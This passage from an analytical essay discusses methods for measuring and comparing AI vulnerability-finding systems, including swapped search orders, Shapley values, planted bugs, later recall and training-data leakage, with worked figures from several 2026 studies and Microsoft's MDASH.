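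However, the four groups are broad. If the easiest flaws in each group are removed first, the remaining ones are harder than the group's average, and the estimate of 47 is too low. The figures also come only from flaws that these seven models could find, and they count a flaw twice if two models found it. Of the 54 attacks in the first two groups that no longer worked, Microsoft's updates stopped 6 without repairing the reported flaw. Of the 20 crashes that no longer occurred, only 10 matched a repair of the reported flaw.

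### The find rate among survivors

An evaluator can measure how well a system finds what others missed by calculating the share of the remaining items that the system finds. For the hard items that A leaves behind, this share is 0.4 for B and 0.1 for a fresh run of A. Nobody knows how many items remain in live software, but an evaluator can calculate the share directly on a test with known flaws.

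In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 past code changes in Firefox, V8, OpenSSL and six other projects. Each change had either introduced a vulnerability that somebody later found or failed to remove one. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 148 of the vulnerabilities. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, identified all but 4 of these and 58 others, for a total of 202.

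Suppose all 265 vulnerabilities had been in one live program, and engineers had fixed everything the first model found before the second started.

| Order of search | First model's finds | Second model's new finds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Sol | 148 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Sol, then GPT-5.6 Sol | 202 | 4 |

If the two models had searched in the order OpenAI released them, GPT-6 Sol, the better model, would have reported less than half as many new finds as GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model's find rate among the vulnerabilities the other missed ranks them correctly. GPT-6 Sol found 58 of the 117 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol missed (50 per cent), while GPT-5.6 Sol found 4 of the 63 that GPT-6 Sol missed (6 per cent).

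The 50 per cent figure is partly luck, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have found some of its 117 misses on a second attempt. In the 60/40 pool, a second run of A finds 27 per cent of what its first run missed. Evaluators should therefore rerun the older model on its misses for comparison. Yang and colleagues ran each model only once per change, but a split of 58 to 4 is far too uneven to be chance.

Swapping the search order gives the same kind of evidence for tools A and B. B finds about 26 new items after A, and A finds about 5 after B. If both tools have searched the same frozen version, the evaluator can calculate these numbers from their lists of findings without running more searches. A real swap, with fixes between the searches, is worth doing only if the first search changes what the second can do. For example, fixing a shallow bug can expose a deeper one, and an old report can give the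 second tool a lead.

Swapped-order tests are a proposal for bug-finding tools, but researchers have long used a related method to compare solvers (programs for logic and scheduling problems). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the Shapley value, which is the average improvement a solver brings when it joins each possible set of other solvers. With only A and B, a tool's Shapley value is the average of what it finds when it goes first and what it adds when it goes second. The value is (73 + 25.8)/2, or about 49, for B and (52 + 4.8)/2, or about 28, for A.

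In *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) argue that the ordinary Shapley value is unfair to older algorithms that were an advance when they appeared, and they propose a version that accounts for when each algorithm was introduced. If we count only the order in which A came first, A gets 52 and B gets 26, which are the raw discovery counts. Raw counts can therefore be a fair record of what each tool contributed, even when they are a poor guide to which tool is better.

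A tool's Shapley value also depends on which other tools are in the comparison. If an exact copy of B were added, B's value would fall from 49 to 29. A tool that is weak overall can still score well if it has unusual strengths. According to *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022), the solver Yuck ranked low in a 2021 competition but made an important contribution to the best combination of solvers.

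### One snapshot at equal effort

Having every system search the same frozen snapshot is established practice, and it removes the need to correct for earlier searching. The evaluator still has to choose a unit of effort. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same number of output tokens. At list prices, the whole test cost $208 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $9,788 for Claude Opus 5, so equal spending would have given DeepSeek about 47 times as many tokens as Opus.

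More money might not have helped DeepSeek much, at least in the same harness, since it found 10, 7 and 2 bugs in successive thirds of its budget. The evaluator can publish the number of finds at several points in the budget, with both tokens and cost, so readers can choose the comparison they need. A smaller budget may be enough for a ranking. In this test, the four best models were already in their final order after the first third of the tokens.

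Repeated runs show which gaps between models are larger than the variation between runs. When GPT-6 Sol searched all twelve components three times with the same tools, its highest and lowest totals differed by up to 21 per cent of the average. Its lead over Opus, 116 bugs to 56, is much larger than that. But DeepSeek found 19 bugs, Kimi K3 found 15 and GLM 5.3 found 13, and another run could easily reverse their order.

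### Detection rates on new code

Newly written code has not been searched much for flaws, so capability can be measured as the share of flaws in new changes that a system detects. Project Zero's comparison of a fuzzer and an AI agent on V8 used such code. Yang and colleagues published detection rates for their eight models, ranging from 32.5 per cent for MiniMax M3 to 78.1 per cent for Grok 4.6.

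Four models found about three in four flaws and were statistically tied. They also tied on the easy flaws, which nearly all the other models found. On the contested flaws, which few models found, they identified about half, while the other four identified at most one in five. Reporting easy and contested flaws separately shows this difference, which an overall score would partly hide.

Such a test can include only flaws that somebody later discovered, so the true detection rates are probably lower. Each code change also shows the model where to look, and Yang and colleagues limited each change to 30 files and 2,000 changed lines. A high rate is therefore weak evidence that a system could find an old flaw somewhere in a million lines of code.

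New code may also have been searched already. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now all offer agents that review changes before developers merge them. If a project uses one, its easy flaws may be gone before another system searches the code. A falling detection rate on merged code could then reflect better reviewing, so evaluators would have to test systems on the change as the developer first wrote it.

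A system can raise its rate by reporting more findings. If only the first finding in each report counts, Grok's rate falls from 78 per cent to between 46 and 56 per cent. The rate also depends on the scoring rule. In 68 per cent of the misses, the model reported a different fault in a file that contained the flaw, so an evaluator who checked only the file name would have counted those as successes.

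### Planted bugs

Evaluators can also plant bugs in a program, so that they know the full list and can make a new set when the old one becomes too easy. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes such a test of MDASH, a system that coordinates more than 100 AI agents. Microsoft ran MDASH on an unpublished device driver that the company uses in job interviews and that contains 21 deliberate vulnerabilities. MDASH found all 21 without a false alarm. A perfect score on so few bugs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 84 per cent, and a better system could not score higher.

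Planted bugs may also be unrepresentative. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) explains that automatic methods place bugs along routes through the program that are already known to be reachable. This guarantees that the bugs can be triggered, but it favours places close to code that is easy to reach. Random placement would not solve the problem, because nobody would know whether the bugs could be triggered.

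*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) compared 2,669 planted bugs with 80 real vulnerabilities and found that the planted ones did not reproduce key properties of the real ones, including the conditions needed to trigger them. According to the paper, a tool can do well on planted bugs but badly on real programs. A high score on planted bugs is therefore best used as a minimum requirement, since a tool that misses simple planted bugs is unlikely to find subtle real ones.

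### Later recall

An evaluator can also run a system on a snapshot and then build the list of flaws from bugs that other people later find in that version. The later recall is the share of those bugs that the system had reported. Two groups published versions of this measure in 2026, each using an old snapshot whose later fixes were already known.

Paina and colleagues took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best of ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8 per cent of them. Kim and colleagues listed 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in the nine months after their snapshot of Windows. Of those fixes, 58 would block an attack by at least one of the seven models, and 37 would block an attack by GPT-6 Sol, which gives it a later recall of 16 per cent (37 of 228).

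These figures are low because the models and the maintainers found different bugs, not because most of the models' reports were wrong. A panel of AI judges, whose verdicts largely agreed with a human grader's, confirmed 84 per cent of the finds that matched no fix on Paina and colleagues' list. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19 per cent of the models' finds and 10 per cent of the maintainers' fixes. Missing support for some kind of input made up 8 per cent of the models' finds and 18 per cent of the fixes.

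Later recall thus favors systems that look for the same kinds of flaws as the people who search after them. A system that finds 40 serious flaws of a kind nobody else looks for would score zero. Later recall also favors systems that submit many reports. Among the models that Paina and colleagues tested, recall rose almost in proportion to the number of reports, so an evaluator should also publish the share of reports that are valid.

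The list of later finds has errors and omissions. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their listed bugs by hand and rejected 12. Kim and colleagues list eight vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in the Windows network driver tcpip.sys between January and September, but Microsoft credits MDASH with ten in that driver in the April and May updates. Their list leaves out flaws that require a special configuration, which may explain part of the gap.

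A test that runs forward in time can also understate a system's recall if maintainers promptly fix everything it reports, because nobody else can then find those bugs in later versions. If the system found 50 of 100 bugs, other people could find only the remaining 50, and its recall measured against their finds would be near zero. To avoid this, the evaluator could give outsiders the old snapshot or count duplicate reports that arrive before the fixes. Keeping the system's finds secret would also preserve the measure, but it would leave users exposed to known flaws.

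### Fixes in the training data

Restoring an old version of a program brings back its bugs, but a model without internet access may still have memorised the fixes during training. Kim and colleagues compared the date of each fix with each model's training cutoff, or with its release date if the developer had published no cutoff. Of the 248 finds, 27 (11 per cent) could have come from memorised fixes. Removing them made only Kimi K3 and DeepSeek swap places in the ranking. Kim and colleagues also tested whether four models with known cutoffs did better on bugs whose fixes could have been in their training data. They found no clear difference, but the result was too imprecise to rule out an effect of up to about twofold in either direction.

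The other two tests were also inconclusive. Paina and colleagues found no sign that models did better on earlier fixes. Yang and colleagues could test five models. Four had detection rates several points lower for flaws fixed after their cutoffs, but chance could explain the differences.

The safest rule is to score only flaws whose fixes became public after the latest cutoff of any model in the comparison. For the four Windows models with known cutoffs, this would keep 171 of the 228 fixes. The rule is not enough for complete systems, because a harness can also contain leaked knowledge. Microsoft built MDASH's agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, so a fix could have shaped the system even if it was not in any model's training data.

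### Stand-ins for difficulty

All of these methods take time, so evaluators often judge how difficult a find was by something easier to observe, commonly the age of the bug. But Yang and colleagues found little or no connection between how long a flaw had been in the code and how often models found it. A developer can also get impressive ages by pointing a system at old code that nobody has examined.

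Severity can even be inversely related to apparent difficulty. In the Windows test, 71 per cent of the flaws that only crashed the system survived nine months of fixes, compared with about 15 per cent of those that let an attacker run code or gain privileges. This is more likely because Microsoft and outside researchers concentrate on the dangerous flaws than because the least harmful ones are the hardest to find. Instructing a system to look only for serious flaws would probably raise the average severity of its findings without making it more capable.

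Bounty prices reflect both a flaw's severity and the company's priorities. Kim and colleagues valued each flaw at Microsoft's maximum general award for its type, from $500 for a crash to $8,000 for gaining privileges. DeepSeek's 19 bugs were worth $68,000 and Grok 4.7's 25 bugs were worth $57,500, which reversed the two models' ranking by number of bugs. Grok would have stayed ahead if DeepSeek had found two fewer $8,000 bugs. The prices don't measure difficulty, and a company can change them at any time. Curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026, so flaws found in it after that would be worth nothing on this measure.

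The number of earlier scans is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but scans differ greatly. After ten scans by tool A, hardly any easy items would remain in the 60/40 pool, but about 14 of the 40 hard ones would. Items that A can never find would all remain, even if another tool could find them easily. Ten scans with one tool are therefore much weaker evidence that the remaining items are difficult than one scan with each of ten different tools. The total also omits private scans.

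Logs of what earlier systems read are more precise. The models in the Windows test made 110 finds that still worked on the September build. For 77 of these, another model had already read the same function by the same point in its budget and never reported a flaw there. In one case, all six other models had read the function early in their searches, and GLM 5.3 reported the flaw much later. But a model can open a function without examining it closely, so a careless model that opened everything would make every other model's finds look difficult. GLM read 113 of the 154 functions in which any model found a flaw, and reported flaws in 13 of them.

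The number of other systems that find a flaw is probably the best of these signs of difficulty, as long as all of them had the chance to find it. But that number depends on which systems are included. Adding five models that all miss the same kind of flaw would make every flaw of that kind look hard.

To earn the top grade in the review by Lbath and colleagues, a system must show expert precision on code that has been examined for years, and the evidence must include details that outsiders can check. If no expert's rate has been published, about nine in ten of the system's reports must be correct. Claude Mythos Preview received this grade in May 2026, after independent firms confirmed 90.6 per cent of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

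This is good evidence that the model's reports on heavily searched code were reliable. But precision does not show how many flaws a system misses. A cautious system with 9 valid reports out of 10 would meet the standard, while one with 90 valid reports out of 150 would not, although it found ten times as many flaws. There is also no higher grade, so the measure cannot distinguish between two systems that both reach this one. A developer could exploit the phrase "examined for years" by searching recently added code in a famous old program, unless reviewers check the age of the lines containing each flaw.

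### What to report with a count

Most misleading comparisons would be easier to spot if developers published the targets, versions, effort, earlier searches, duplicates and validation with every count. This list is a proposal, but parts of it follow published advice. For example, Lbath and colleagues ask finders to publish how many targets and reports each result is based on.

The reported targets should include those where the system found nothing. In the Windows test, 35 of the 84 searches produced no valid bug. Without a complete list, a developer can choose the targets that suit its model. GPT-6 Sol found twice as many bugs as Opus overall, but Opus was ahead by 12 to 4 in three of the twelve components (afd.sys, cldflt.sys and vhdmp.sys). An advertisement that cited only those three would be accurate but would mislead readers about overall performance.

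With the exact version, other people can repeat the search and work out how much of the code was new. The measure of effort should include runs, tokens, money and human expert hours. The record of earlier searches should list the tools that had already examined the code and whether the new system could read their reports.

To account for duplicates, the developer should explain what it counts as one item and how many items others had already reported. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for mobile apps, reports three separate counts. Agents succeeded in 76 test configurations, which led to only 19 different vulnerabilities. Separately, the project lists 23 previously unreported findings, 12 of which maintainers confirmed. This list excludes a flaw in ownCloud's Android app that already had a CVE identifier. Validation figures should likewise separate candidates, submissions and accepted findings,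 as Pesoli and colleagues recommend.

In May 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had used the MDASH system to find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication code.

| Item | What Microsoft's account of the 16 gives | What a comparison would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Six components, with ten of the finds in tcpip.sys | Components where MDASH found nothing |
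| Versions | Fixes in the May updates, two of them dated to April | The builds that MDASH searched |
| Effort | More than 100 agents and several models | Cost, running time and the researchers' hours |
| Earlier searches | A description of tcpip.sys as heavily reviewed | Which tools had searched it, and when |
| Duplicates | Automatic merging of equivalent findings | Whether outsiders had reported any of the 16 |
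| Validation | A CVE identifier for each, four of them rated critical | How many candidates the researchers rejected |

The claim is good evidence that MDASH and its users can find serious flaws in important code. It cannot show whether MDASH is better than another system or how much of the work the researchers did.

Microsoft also tested MDASH on old versions of two drivers. MDASH rediscovered 96 per cent of 28 past cases in clfs.sys, which handles log files, and all 7 in tcpip.sys. A result of 7 out of 7 is compatible with a true rate as low as 59 per cent. Those 7 cases came from five years of reports, and MDASH's users then found 10 new flaws in the same driver. The old cases were evidently a small part of what the driver contained, and probably easier to find. Microsoft cautions that these results do not predict how many of the next flaws MDASH will find.

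A stronger test would use the December 2025 build that Kim and colleagues searched. Microsoft could give MDASH and its rivals the same budget on all twelve components and publish the results, including searches that found nothing. It could then score the systems on flaws that outsiders reported after the models' training data ended and after Microsoft had finished building MDASH's agents.
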